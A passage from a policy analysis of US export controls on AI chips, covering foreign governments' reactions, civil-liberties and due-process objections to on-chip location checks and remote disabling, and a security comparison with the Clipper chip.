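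Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not agree to stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Under the condition he described, American companies may export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. This condition does not concern the chips that Malaysian data centres import, so his remarks are better evidence of his general position than of his view of the November rule. He did not expect the condition to cause trouble, "because we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries.

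Five days later Anwar said that tens of thousands of workers could be affected and that two ministers would ask chip manufacturers about the impact. He had discussed the matter with Singapore's prime minister and hoped to discuss it with Indonesia's president. He said a common position among Southeast Asian countries would strengthen their case (The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026)). Neither Anwar nor Johari mentioned location verification, usage licences or remote disabling in these reported remarks.

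Singapore's government has been more accommodating. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but would act firmly against businesses that use Singapore to get around them and could help American officials carry out checks. It already did so in June 2025, when BIS inspected goods and documents on site at Megaspeed, the cloud company later at the centre of the Senate's questions to Huang. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) also explains why trade statistics may make Singapore look worse than it deserves. According to 2025 figures, sales booked there made up 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but only 1 percent of the chips were used there. Most go straight to their final destinations without entering the country.

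Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, has asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*). On 17 November she and the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, agreed to work on practical arrangements. None of these statements addresses on-chip controls, but Wong's offer suggests what Singapore would lose under them. BIS visited Megaspeed with the government's help. A compulsory location check would run every day without anyone asking Singapore, which would lose the chance to refuse or set terms. Singapore seems willing to agree, so the loss is small in practice, though a country on worse terms with Washington might feel it more.

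Brazil objects partly because the rule does not explain why the country is on the list, according to The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026), which considers the most likely reason to be a TikTok data centre under construction at the port of Pecém. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, stresses that the rule is not an embargo, but lets Washington approve or refuse deals by its own security criteria. He thinks it could affect the federal government's purchase of a supercomputer. President Lula's government was assessing the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026).

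Honest firms in these countries face restrictions because of dishonest ones. Rudometkin, the American supplier with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that he supported extra safeguards but worried about "vilifying an entire region". Country lists do treat a careful operator in Johor the same as a front company on the same street, at least until BIS has read both applications. Checking individual chips would be a fairer way to tell them apart, so law-abiding buyers in listed countries have more reason to want location verification than buyers in Norway or Japan do.

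### Malaysia's own permit rule

Malaysia had already tried to police diversion itself. On 14 July 2025 its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting advanced AI chips of American origin, or moving them through the country, needed a permit, effective immediately. The rule relied on a catch-all clause in the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which requires companies to give the authorities at least 30 days' notice when they know or suspect that goods will be misused. The ministry said it was closing a gap while it considered adding the chips to its regular list of controlled goods. Earlier that month Bloomberg had reported that the US government was drafting restrictions on chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, which gave the ministry a reason to act quickly.

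Malaysia's permit rule avoids the sovereignty objection because Malaysian officials enforce a Malaysian law in Malaysia, and no American agency needs access to the chips. But the rule covers chips leaving the country, and a smuggler is unlikely to apply for a permit. Officials can't tell that chips are missing unless they know which ones arrived.

In December 2026 Johari asked parliament how the Americans expected Malaysia to enforce their rules when "we don't even know who are importing these chips" (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). He had asked the US government for a list of buyers so that Malaysia could keep records and see whether the chips were later shipped elsewhere (Free Malaysia Today, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to aid enforcement*, 2026). Malaysia had also begun reviewing past shipments for illegal re-exports,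 with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

Sixteen months after the permit rule began, the Malaysian government could not say who owned the chips it covered. That is a serious weakness in any plan to leave enforcement to host countries. It also shows that the government wants information about the chips' locations for itself, so its objection is not to that information being collected.

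Location verification could give host governments better information for enforcing their own chip rules. Checking a chip's signed reply requires only the public key, so a Malaysian regulator could run a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur and see the same results as BIS. Malaysia would then be enforcing its own permit rule rather than being monitored under a US one. The Chip Security Act makes some allowance for foreign privacy and data laws, but no version described so far gives host governments a share in the checks. Adding one would cost little and would meet much of this objection. The US government would probably worry that a corrupt official could warn a smuggler that a chip had failed its check. Sending the results to BIS at the same time would limit the damage.

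### The Gulf and India

Gulf governments have largely accepted American conditions in order to buy chips. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department announced an AI partnership with the United Arab Emirates and said the Emirates had committed to bring their national security regulations closer to American ones, including strong protections against diversion. That November the department authorised two state-backed companies, G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements.

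Supporters of on-chip controls tell buyer countries that a buyer who can prove where its chips are may get chips it would otherwise be refused, and this is the best support for their argument. American officials had worried for years about both countries' links with China, and about G42's in particular, yet both companies got large approvals after accepting oversight. But the Gulf states also had money, cheap energy and direct access to the president, and a mid-sized operator in Thailand could accept the same conditions and still wait months for an answer.

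India's government has sought American chips while also pursuing a domestic alternative. In January 2025 it selected the first GPUs for its subsidised national computing pool, and about 13,000 of the roughly 18,700 were Nvidia H100s. Around the same time, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India aimed to have its own GPU within three to five years. In a joint statement on trade in February 2026, India and the United States said they would significantly increase trade in technology products, including GPUs. The joint statement and Vaishnaw's target concern supply, not tracking or remote shutdown. But the target implies that India is still worried about dependence, and a chip that a foreign key holder could shut down would strengthen the case for spending more on a domestic GPU.

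### Europe and the CLOUD Act

European officials objected in January 2025 when the outgoing Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The rule left 17 of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland, out of the top tier. Two senior members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said in a joint statement that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". According to Morrison Foerster, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The November 2026 rule formally repealed it. Allied objections can therefore have an effect, at least when American companies share them and a new administration is not attached to the policy.

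Europe's older worry is about American access to data. The US Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act in March 2018 to settle a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. A communications or cloud company under American jurisdiction must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" when it receives a valid warrant or other legal order, even if the data are on a server abroad. In some cases, a company can ask a court to cancel an order that conflicts with the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. The EU's data protection law generally does not recognise foreign orders for personal data unless they rest on an international agreement, so a company may be unable to obey both laws.

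In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, the legal affairs director of Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without French approval. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened. Europeans who want public bodies to use European clouds now often cite his answer.

Like the CLOUD Act, chip controls apply American law to American companies' operations in other countries, but the Act gives nobody control over a chip, and a timing check carries none of the data that worry the French Senate. Europeans have tried to avoid this by using European cloud companies, but those companies mostly run Nvidia chips. Nvidia's neocloud requirement could therefore bring an American company back into an otherwise European service. Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de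 ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence reads measurements from the chips and sends them to a cloud service run by Nvidia, but cannot change anything.

Lawyers would have to settle whether the CLOUD Act covers Nvidia's service, but the answer hardly matters for location data, since the tool's stated purpose is to help with BIS audits. It matters more for data on how busy a company's chips are. European customers have a reasonable case for a version that reports only location and uses a server in Europe. They have a much stronger case against remote disabling, because storing data in Europe doesn't protect them if someone in another country can stop the machine that processes it. Foreign users have lost access to American services before, which makes that fear easier to understand.

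### Countries that train models, run them or have no chips

In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Vili Lehdonvirta, Bóxī Wú and Zoe Hawkins, then all connected with the Oxford Internet Institute, offered a way to compare these countries' positions. They recorded which of the largest cloud companies' regions had GPUs, and of what kind. Countries in the Compute North host chips suited to training advanced models, while those in the Compute South host chips more suited to inference, which means running models that are already trained. Countries in the Compute Desert host no public cloud AI chips.

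Countries without data centres specialised for AI are by far the largest group. The *New York Times*, using later data from the Oxford researchers, reported in June 2025 that only 32 countries, about 16 percent of the total, had such centres and more than 150 had none. American and Chinese companies ran over 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations used for AI work. These counts leave out many private and government machines, so a country listed as having none may still have a university cluster.

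The researchers expected countries that host the chips to be better able to impose rules on AI, because a government can inspect or regulate a building on its own territory. On-chip controls would weaken that advantage. If a foreign key holder can refuse to renew a licence for a data centre in Johor, Malaysia gets jobs and tax revenue from hosting it but less authority over the computing than it expected.

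The harm from a shutdown would also differ between these groups of countries. A country in the Compute North might lose a training run, which is expensive but can often resume from a saved copy. One in the Compute South would lose services people are using, such as a hospital's transcription system or a bank's fraud checks. Countries in the Compute Desert have no chips to disable, but they rent from abroad and could lose the same services in a dispute between two other governments. They would have the least say, because neither the chips nor the key would be under their laws.

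### Do promises or threats change purchases?

Supporters say verification will bring buyers more chips, while opponents such as Reber say built-in controls will drive buyers away. Chip purchases should show which prediction is right.

G42 is the clearest evidence that a promise works. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* in December 2023 that the company was cutting back its Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. G42 wanted American chips enough to change suppliers, and it later got them. It is only one company, with unusually large ambitions and close ties to its government, but it made a costly decision rather than just a statement of goodwill. Rudometkin's offer to use Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers win approval is further evidence, though it required much less of him.

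There is little evidence that the threat drives buyers away. In May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced plans to deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's Ascend AI hardware, but her office withdrew the remarks the next day. Even European projects meant to reduce dependence have bought from Nvidia. In June 2025 the French AI company Mistral announced a European cloud with 18,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and Jupiter, Europe's most powerful supercomputer, uses about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Worry about American law seems to affect Europeans' choice of cloud far more than their choice of chip.

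Foreign buyers may keep buying American chips because they have few alternatives, even if they object to the controls. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to companies in China, which left customers elsewhere with few other suppliers. Supply has probably grown since, but many programs still depend on Nvidia's CUDA software. A buyer with no alternative will accept a location check, and might even accept a kill switch, while quietly funding the development of an alternative. Sales could then fall suddenly years later, when a rival's chips become good enough.

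BIS could make the promise more believable by writing it into a rule. The November rule already exempts American-owned companies in the five listed countries from the licence requirement if the seller meets the reporting duties. BIS could offer the same exemption to any buyer whose chips pass regular location checks and whose customers pass screening. If operators in Johor and São Paulo signed up quickly, that would be good evidence that they consider the chips worth the checks.

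The effect of tracking alone will be harder to measure. Nvidia announced its tracking requirement for neoclouds eleven days after the licence rule took effect, so a fall in Malaysian orders could be due to either. Neoclouds in countries such as Norway and Japan would be a better test, because they face the tracking requirement without the new country-wide licence.

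## The civil-liberties objection

The Malaysian government wants records of who holds American chips, so a Malaysian company that wants to keep its business private can't count on its own government to object. Civil-liberties critics defend the interests of owners and users in any country. They make three complaints that are easy to confuse: that data about chips expose what organisations are doing, that owners should control their machines, and that a licence or shutdown can punish someone before any hearing. The privacy complaint is about monitoring, so it applies to some degree to every on-chip control. The ownership and due-process complaints are about power over the machine, and they apply most strongly to usage licences and remote disabling.

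### What chip data reveal

A timing check accurate to 50 miles places a chip within a circle of about 7,900 square miles, roughly the area of Wales. That alone reveals very little, especially about a data centre whose address is public. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The article uses this to argue that tracking won't work, but it is also a good privacy argument, because officials who learn little from a chip's location have a reason to ask who owns the server and who rents it.

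The Chip Security Act would supply some of that context through its register of exported chips and their end-users. The June 2026 text from the U.S. House of Representatives would let Commerce demand these details from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security or distribution. With a complete register, an official could add up how much compute each organisation has abroad and notice a new cluster before its owner announces it. In export law, the end-user is normally whoever receives and uses the goods, so for a rented chip it is usually the cloud company and not its customers. But the text also asks Commerce to look for ways to detect illegal *access* to chips, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without knowing who the customers are.

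Supporters such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund say this worry is unfounded because companies would hold the location data and would notify the authorities only on credible evidence of diversion or tampering, with no live feed to any agency. Commerce could run the system that way, and it is probably the best option, but Commerce could also keep a register without suspecting anyone of diversion or tampering. The safeguards are also weak. Shao (2026), a law student at New York University, notes that the original bill required the Secretary of Commerce to prioritise confidentiality only when adding secondary mechanisms. The June text keeps that limitation. It also adopts the export law's confidentiality rule, which keeps licensing information from the public. It doesn't limit how long Commerce may hold the register or which other agencies may see it, though both limits would be easy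 to add.

Data about how much a chip is used are far more revealing. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, who favour regulating AI through its hardware, write in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024) that a data centre operator can see how many chips its customers use, of what type, when, and with how much internet traffic. This is often enough to tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one, because a model that serves the public needs constant traffic, whereas training mostly reads data stored on site.

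Suppose a company runs 20,000 H100s for 60 days with almost no outside traffic. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a training run might achieve 30 percent of that in practice. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the total is

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 5.2 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

This is three times the level at which the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on a model's developer. A competitor who saw the usage records could therefore estimate the new model's scale, which many developers keep secret, and could tell from a later surge in traffic when it went into service. The records could also expose smaller users' secrets. For example, a newspaper that suddenly rents a hundred GPUs for a week may be working through a leaked archive.

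Even an electricity meter can give a rough count of chips. Ansari reports that training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which is what 375 chips rated at 400 watts each would draw. But power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and Ansari found no published study of how often guesses based on it are wrong.

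Software that combines several signals does better. Classifiers trained on data from an MIT supercomputer identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, using measurements such as power, network traffic and memory use. According to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against users who disguise their work.

A classifier that identifies AI training runs with 95 percent accuracy would still cast suspicion on many innocent customers. If a regulator wanted to find 200 training runs among 10,000 computing jobs, and the classifier was right 95 percent of the time about both training runs and other jobs, it would flag 190 of the training runs and 490 of the other jobs. About 72 percent of the flagged jobs would not be training runs, and the regulator would naturally look more closely at all the flagged customers.

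None of these methods shows what the work is about. A classifier can't distinguish a hospital training a model on X-rays from a political party training one on voter files. But O'Gara and colleagues discuss mechanisms that could also verify which data and training techniques a developer used, ideally without exposing the data. If a key holder required this verification to renew a usage licence, the privacy objection would be very strong. The objection to a coarse location check is weak and rests mostly on the register of users that Commerce could build around the check.

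### Who should a machine obey?

The argument about ownership is older than AI chips. In 1999 Microsoft, Intel, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Compaq formed an alliance to promote "trusted computing", which would put a security chip in ordinary PCs. The chip would record which software the computer had started and could prove this to a remote company. Nvidia's GPUs now offer the same capability, called attestation. In 2002 Microsoft announced Palladium, a plan to build similar protections into Windows.

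Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, responded with an essay that began, "Who should your computer take its orders from?" He called the technology "treacherous computing" because film studios and software companies could use it to enforce their own rules on other people's machines. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, made the case in more detail in a widely read FAQ. If a document opens only on a computer that proves it is running approved software, the software's maker can lock out competitors. Whoever sets the rules could also make an unwelcome document unreadable everywhere.

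In 2003, Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, proposed an "owner override" as a compromise. Attestation helps owners find out whether an intruder has changed their software. The override would have kept this benefit but let an owner at the keyboard make the computer attest to anything, true or false, so outsiders could no longer rely on attestation to check up on the owner.

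An owner override would make location verification useless, because a smuggler with a chip in Shenzhen could have it report that it was in Malaysia. The check works only if the chip can produce evidence that its holder can't forge. The ownership objection therefore applies even to the mildest on-chip control, and no design will remove it. Location verification is still a small intrusion, because the owner can run any program on the chip.

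The predictions of 2002 came partly true. Security chips became standard in PCs, and Windows 11 officially requires one, but most PC owners can still install what they like. On phones and game consoles, the manufacturer often decides which programs can run. In 2009 Amazon remotely deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' Kindle readers, after finding that the company selling the book lacked the rights to it.

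Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights activist, broadened the argument in a December 2011 talk about what he called the coming war on general computation. A general-purpose computer can run any program, and nobody knows how to build one that runs every program except the forbidden ones. The closest substitute is a computer that monitors its user and intervenes, so banning a few programs tends to require surveillance of every program.

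Doctorow's argument applies well to AI chips, which do the same multiplications for a weather forecast as for a chatbot. Enforcing a usage licence that forbade particular kinds of training would require some way to inspect every job. The argument is much weaker against a location check or a simple cap on clock cycles, since neither depends on which program is running.

Remote disabling can't be confined to thieves and smugglers, even if, as a defender might argue, they have no ownership rights to lose. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in the Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some of it reached Chechnya, where the thieves found that someone had locked it remotely. Doctorow pointed out that a company able to lock a stolen tractor can also lock any farmer's tractor, perhaps because a government or a hacker has made it do so. Likewise, to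 disable the small share of AI chips that smugglers take, the manufacturer would have to build the mechanism into all of them.

Montana has written a version of the ownership argument into law. Its Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed in April 2025, requires government restrictions on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A state law can't override federal export rules, but the act shows that the idea has support well beyond free-software activists.

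### Punishment before a hearing

A government normally has to make its case before it fines a company. With a remote shutdown, the chip stops first, and the owner then has to persuade someone to turn it back on. An expiring licence doesn't even require the key holder to accuse anyone, because a lost form or a slow official can stop the chip just as a finding of guilt would.

Waiting for an appeal could ruin an innocent company. If a firm spends $300 million on 10,000 H100s and expects them to last five years, each idle day wastes about $164,000 of hardware. A firm that won its appeal after 90 days would have lost almost $15 million, not counting the customers who had left. Even a low error rate per chip would also lead to frequent mistakes across a large cluster, as O'Gara and colleagues warn in discussing false alerts. If each chip had a one-in-100,000 chance per day of a wrongful shutdown,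 a cluster of 10,000 would have nearly a 10 percent chance every day of losing at least one, which can interrupt a whole training run.

The US Supreme Court has dealt with a similar issue. In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), it struck down Florida and Pennsylvania laws that let sellers have goods seized from buyers before any hearing. Margarita Fuentes, one of the buyers, had lost a stove and a stereo in a dispute over payments. Later decisions relaxed the rule, and the Court has long accepted that officials may act before a hearing in an emergency. In 1908, for example, it allowed Chicago to seize and destroy rotten food.

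Export law already has an emergency power of this kind. To prevent an imminent violation, BIS can issue a temporary denial order that cuts a company off from American goods for up to 180 days, without hearing its side first. The order is severe, but unlike a remote shutdown, it leaves the company's existing machines running while the company appeals.

Heim and colleagues suggest a sensible test, which is to act in advance only when the harm would be too large for anyone to make up for afterwards, as with catastrophes and threats to national security. A data centre helping someone build a biological weapon would easily meet this test, but a chip that misses a location check would not, because it may only have a faulty network connection, and officials can investigate while it runs.

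A licensing system could be made fairer by requiring the key holder to give 30 days' notice of a refusal, state its reasons, and keep the licence valid while an independent body hears an appeal. A guilty owner would gain some extra computing time, but a smuggled chip may already have been running for a year or more, so another month or two would rarely matter. Any exception for emergencies would need a narrow definition, or officials would be tempted to use it in ordinary cases.

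### What advocates of compute governance concede

Some of the plainest warnings come from people who want governments to regulate compute. Heim and colleagues write that intrusive measures risk "infringing on civil liberties, propping up the powerful, and entrenching authoritarian regimes", and that "some things are better ungoverned". They expect leaks as more people gain access to sensitive data, and they worry that companies might capture the regulator or that officials might abuse their position. O'Gara and colleagues, writing about the hardware a year later, accept that careless designs could help governments watch their citizens and suppress legitimate activity.

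Heim and colleagues propose leaving small-scale computing alone and applying identity checks only to direct buyers of very large amounts of compute. They also want legal limits on what regulators may ask for, along with public consultation, whistleblower protection, internal watchdogs, public reports and the chance to go to court.

The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act meets some of these conditions. It covers only data-centre products, and it would require Commerce to consult the public, including privacy experts, and to send Congress unclassified reports, though these could have a classified annex. The text does badly on access to the courts because it adopts section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts export-control decisions from the ordinary federal law on judicial review. A company accused of breaking the rules would still get a hearing before a fine, and could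 argue that Commerce had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. But a company that thought Commerce had unreasonably refused it a licence would have little basis for a court challenge.

That gap is tolerable while the worst consequence of a failed check is an investigation or a refused shipment. It would be much more serious if Commerce used its export powers to require usage licences, because the same exemption would presumably cover a decision to let a company's chips stop working.

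### Silence from the main civil-liberties groups

As of early December 2026, none of the best-known civil-liberties groups appears to have taken a public position on the Chip Security Act or the related chip bills, including EFF, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and Access Now. The organised opposition has come from trade associations and computer-security specialists. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, for example, objects that location checks could make chips easier to attack.

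The groups' silence does not indicate approval or opposition. The most likely explanation is that the bill mainly affects companies' servers abroad, whereas the fight over trusted computing was about ordinary people's PCs. Opponents of the bill can fairly use the arguments EFF made in 2003, but they can't claim its support. These groups would find it much harder to ignore Representative Foster's planned bill to require a licence for operating advanced GPUs if it applied inside the United States.

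### Gaming cards and home computers

The first version of the Chip Security Act covered some consumer hardware. PC Gamer's *US senator announces a bill requiring geotracking in high end GPUs* noted that the export categories it covered had included Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, since 2023. A player in Germany could therefore have had a card with location verification, though the bill wouldn't have applied to cards sold and kept in the United States.

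The July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), removed gaming cards from the bill. The June 2026 text also excludes ordinary central processors and network switches, and it requires Commerce to keep updating the definition so that it covers only data-centre products. Unless the negotiators have changed this in the final defence bill, the chip requirements will not affect gamers.

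The exemption could face opposition. O'Gara and colleagues report that some customers have bought gaming GPUs in bulk and linked them for AI training, against Nvidia's terms of service. If location checks made data-centre chips harder to smuggle, more buyers in China would try this, and some members of Congress would want to extend the checks to gaming GPUs.

Some critics expect restrictions on home computing anyway. Muffett, in a post also titled *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, quoted the argument by Heim and colleagues alongside an earlier prediction that laws would soon limit how much computing power people may have at home. The pairing is unfair to Heim and colleagues, whose first safeguard is to leave small-scale computing alone. But the worry has some basis, because home computers keep getting faster and any fixed limit on performance will eventually cover them. Export rules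 covered the RTX 4090 graphics card about a year after it went on sale. Defining restricted chips by data-centre use is safer for consumers than defining them by speed.

### What *Carpenter* means for American users

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's phone location records. Investigators had obtained 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's records without one, giving them nearly 13,000 location points. Under earlier decisions, the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, generally did not protect information people had shared with a company. The Court declined to extend that rule to these records because a phone goes almost everywhere its owner goes and the phone company logs its location automatically.

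*Carpenter* implies that the government can't always avoid the Fourth Amendment by getting a chip's location data from a company such as Nvidia, but it doesn't imply that tracking a GPU is a search. Tracking a server in a rack doesn't reveal anyone's visits to a doctor or a political meeting. The phone records placed Carpenter within an area of four square miles at most, while a timing check with a 50-mile radius covers an area about 2,000 times as large. The Court also said it was not ruling on collection for foreign affairs or national security, which is how the government would probably describe export enforcement. *Carpenter* would matter more if checks applied to personal laptops, or if usage reports revealed what an individual had been doing.

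An American cloud company would do better to cite *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). The city had required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, and the Supreme Court struck the rule down because hotels could not first have a neutral decision-maker review the demand. A demand for a cloud company's customer list looks rather similar. Under *Patel*, the company could contest the demand before complying, but it would have no permanent right to refuse.

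Most owners of tracked chips could not invoke either case, because the June text excludes chips inside the United States and the Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. A Malaysian neocloud, for example, would have to rely on Malaysian law or its contract with Nvidia.

Contracts can also avoid constitutional limits in the United States, because the Constitution restrains governments and not private companies. If Nvidia chose on its own to extend its Fleet Intelligence requirement from foreign neoclouds to American customers, those customers could complain about the terms of sale but would have no Fourth Amendment claim against the company. They would have a better case if the government had told Nvidia to collect the data.

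A compulsory licence to run AI chips inside the United States would also raise a free-speech question. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, with EFF's backing, challenged a rule that required an export licence to publish encryption code. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the rule was an unlawful restraint on speech. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing, so the case left no binding precedent. Courts have also not settled whether training an AI model counts as speech. But they have been especially hostile to licences for expression that officials can withhold without a deadline or prompt judicial review, and a usage licence with no right of appeal would fit that description.

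## Whether built-in controls make chips less secure

Civil-liberties critics worry mostly about what a government or manufacturer might do with its power over a chip, while security engineers worry about who else might get that power, such as a foreign intelligence service, a criminal gang or an employee with a grudge. People confuse this argument by using "backdoor" for three things with very different risks: secret access to a chip, a function that openly reports information about it, and an openly announced command that stops it.

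### What a thief or an insider could do

Secret access is the most dangerous kind. An owner who doesn't know about it can't watch for misuse or turn it off, and outside experts can't check it for mistakes. An insider could use it for years without anyone looking for traces. None of the US bills proposes it, and nobody has shown that Nvidia's chips contain it.

A location check only reports where a chip is. Each chip keeps its own private key and the landmark servers need only public keys, so there is no central store of secrets that would give access to the chips. A thief who extracted one chip's key could impersonate that chip, and one who stole the key that the manufacturer uses to certify its chips could pass off fake devices as genuine. Either theft would undermine the checks, but neither would give the thief control of a working GPU. An insider at the company running the servers could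 leak the records or mark a missing chip as present. Marking a missing chip as present is probably the most likely abuse, since a smuggler would pay well for it.

Anyone who has the key to a stop command can stop every chip the command reaches. Usage licences carry a different risk. Reuters reported in 2025 that Representative Foster was planning a bill to keep unlicensed chips from booting up. A thief with the key to such a system could issue free licences, which would help smugglers but wouldn't stop any chips. To stop honest owners' chips, an attacker would have to keep the licence provider offline until the owners' licences ran out. Suppose owners always renewed on the last day and renewals were spread evenly. A one-day outage would then stop about 3 percent of chips if licences lasted a month, and all of them if licences lasted a day.

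### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip, the US government project that Reber cited as a warning, was a response to a device AT&T announced in 1992 that encrypted telephone calls. The government worried that criminals would use the device to escape wiretaps. Matt Blaze, who was starting his career at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, recalled in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an encryption chip with a way in for the police. AT&T agreed to use the chip in return for the government's promise to buy a large number of the devices, which sold for over $1,000 each.

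The government announced Clipper in April 1993. Manufacturers normally needed an arms-export licence to sell strong encryption abroad, but they could export Clipper products freely.

Clipper used key escrow, in which a third party keeps copies of users' keys. Every chip had a serial number and its own secret key. The government split each secret key into two shares and gave one to each of two agencies, so that neither could recover the key alone. When two people made a call, their chips agreed on a new key for it. Each chip then encrypted a copy of the call key with its own secret key and sent it in a short package called the Law Enforcement Access Field. Police with a warrant could record the call and the package, read the serial number, collect the two shares, and recover the call key.

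To stop users from leaving the package out, the designers made the receiving chip decrypt nothing until a valid package arrived. But that chip didn't have the other chip's secret key, so it couldn't verify the encrypted key inside. It could check only a checksum, a short number calculated from the call's details. The serial number took 32 of the package's 128 bits and the encrypted key took 80, leaving 16 for the checksum.

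Sixteen bits allow only 65,536 values. In 1994 Blaze experimented with a related device that the NSA had given him, and found that a user could try false packages until one passed. The call would then go through with strong encryption, and the police would find nothing useful in the package. The *New York Times* put the story at the top of its front page.

NIST (1994), the federal standards institute, replied that the system still met its "basic design objective" of secure communications that police could tap with a warrant. NIST was right that communications were still secure, because Blaze hadn't weakened the encryption. But the objective also included police access, which users could now avoid.

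A longer checksum would have solved this problem. If a computer needed an hour to get past a 16-bit checksum, it would need about 32 billion years to get past a 64-bit one. Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed anyway, because the growing store of users' keys was "a very attractive target", and because it required special hardware when software could encrypt calls for almost nothing. AT&T was the only company to build a full product around the chip. The government tried several revised schemes and then gave up. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) write in *Keys under doormats* that the effort ended in 2000 because of pressure from industry and resistance from some American allies.

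### How well the comparison fits location checks

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy cites the Clipper chip as a warning against the Chip Security Act, but misdescribes the flaw Blaze found in it. The flaw let users keep the police out, whereas the Center says it "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor". The flaw is evidence that the person holding a device can defeat a compulsory function, but we can infer little from it about whether strangers can break in.

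Clipper is still a useful comparison for location checks, because a smuggler also has the device in hand and wants to defeat a function the government relies on. Clipper's promoters also offered easier exports as an incentive to companies that accepted the chip, much as supporters of location checks do now.

The comparison with Clipper fails because a timing check poses less danger to honest users. Anyone who stole Clipper's stored keys could have listened to private calls. A timing check needs no such store and gives no access to a chip's data, so a similar theft would expose rough locations at worst. Criminals in 1993 could also avoid Clipper by buying another encryption product, but smugglers have fewer alternatives because their customers want Nvidia's chips in particular.

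The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says location checks differ from Clipper in three ways: they need no new hardware, they can't read data, and companies run them openly, whereas Clipper was "a secret government program". The inability to read data matters most for security. Avoiding new hardware also helps because a manufacturer can repair or remove software, though attackers find flaws in software too. The claim about secrecy is only partly right, because the government classified Clipper's encryption method but announced the backdoor publicly. Public criticism then helped end the program.

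The Clipper chip is a much better comparison for remote disabling. In both cases, a few outsiders hold keys that give them power over everyone's devices, and anyone who stole the keys would gain the same power.

### Do these systems attract attackers?

Clipper sold too poorly to show whether spies would have tried to steal its keys. The argument resumed in 2015, when the FBI director and the British prime minister asked for a way to read encrypted messages. Fifteen computer scientists, including Blaze, wrote *Keys under doormats* in reply.

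Abelson and colleagues gave three general reasons against such access. Companies would have to keep keys that, under good practice, they now delete after each use. Their systems would become more complex, and each new feature can interact with others to create a weakness. The keys would also be concentrated in places that attackers would target, since anyone who stole them could read whatever the police could.

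Deleting old message keys has no real equivalent in chip controls. Complexity is a problem for all chip controls, though a location check needs fairly little new code. The danger of creating a single valuable target for attackers applies mainly to stop commands. Security engineers usually protect a very valuable key by storing it offline or splitting it among several people, but Abelson and colleagues pointed out that police want data too quickly for either method.

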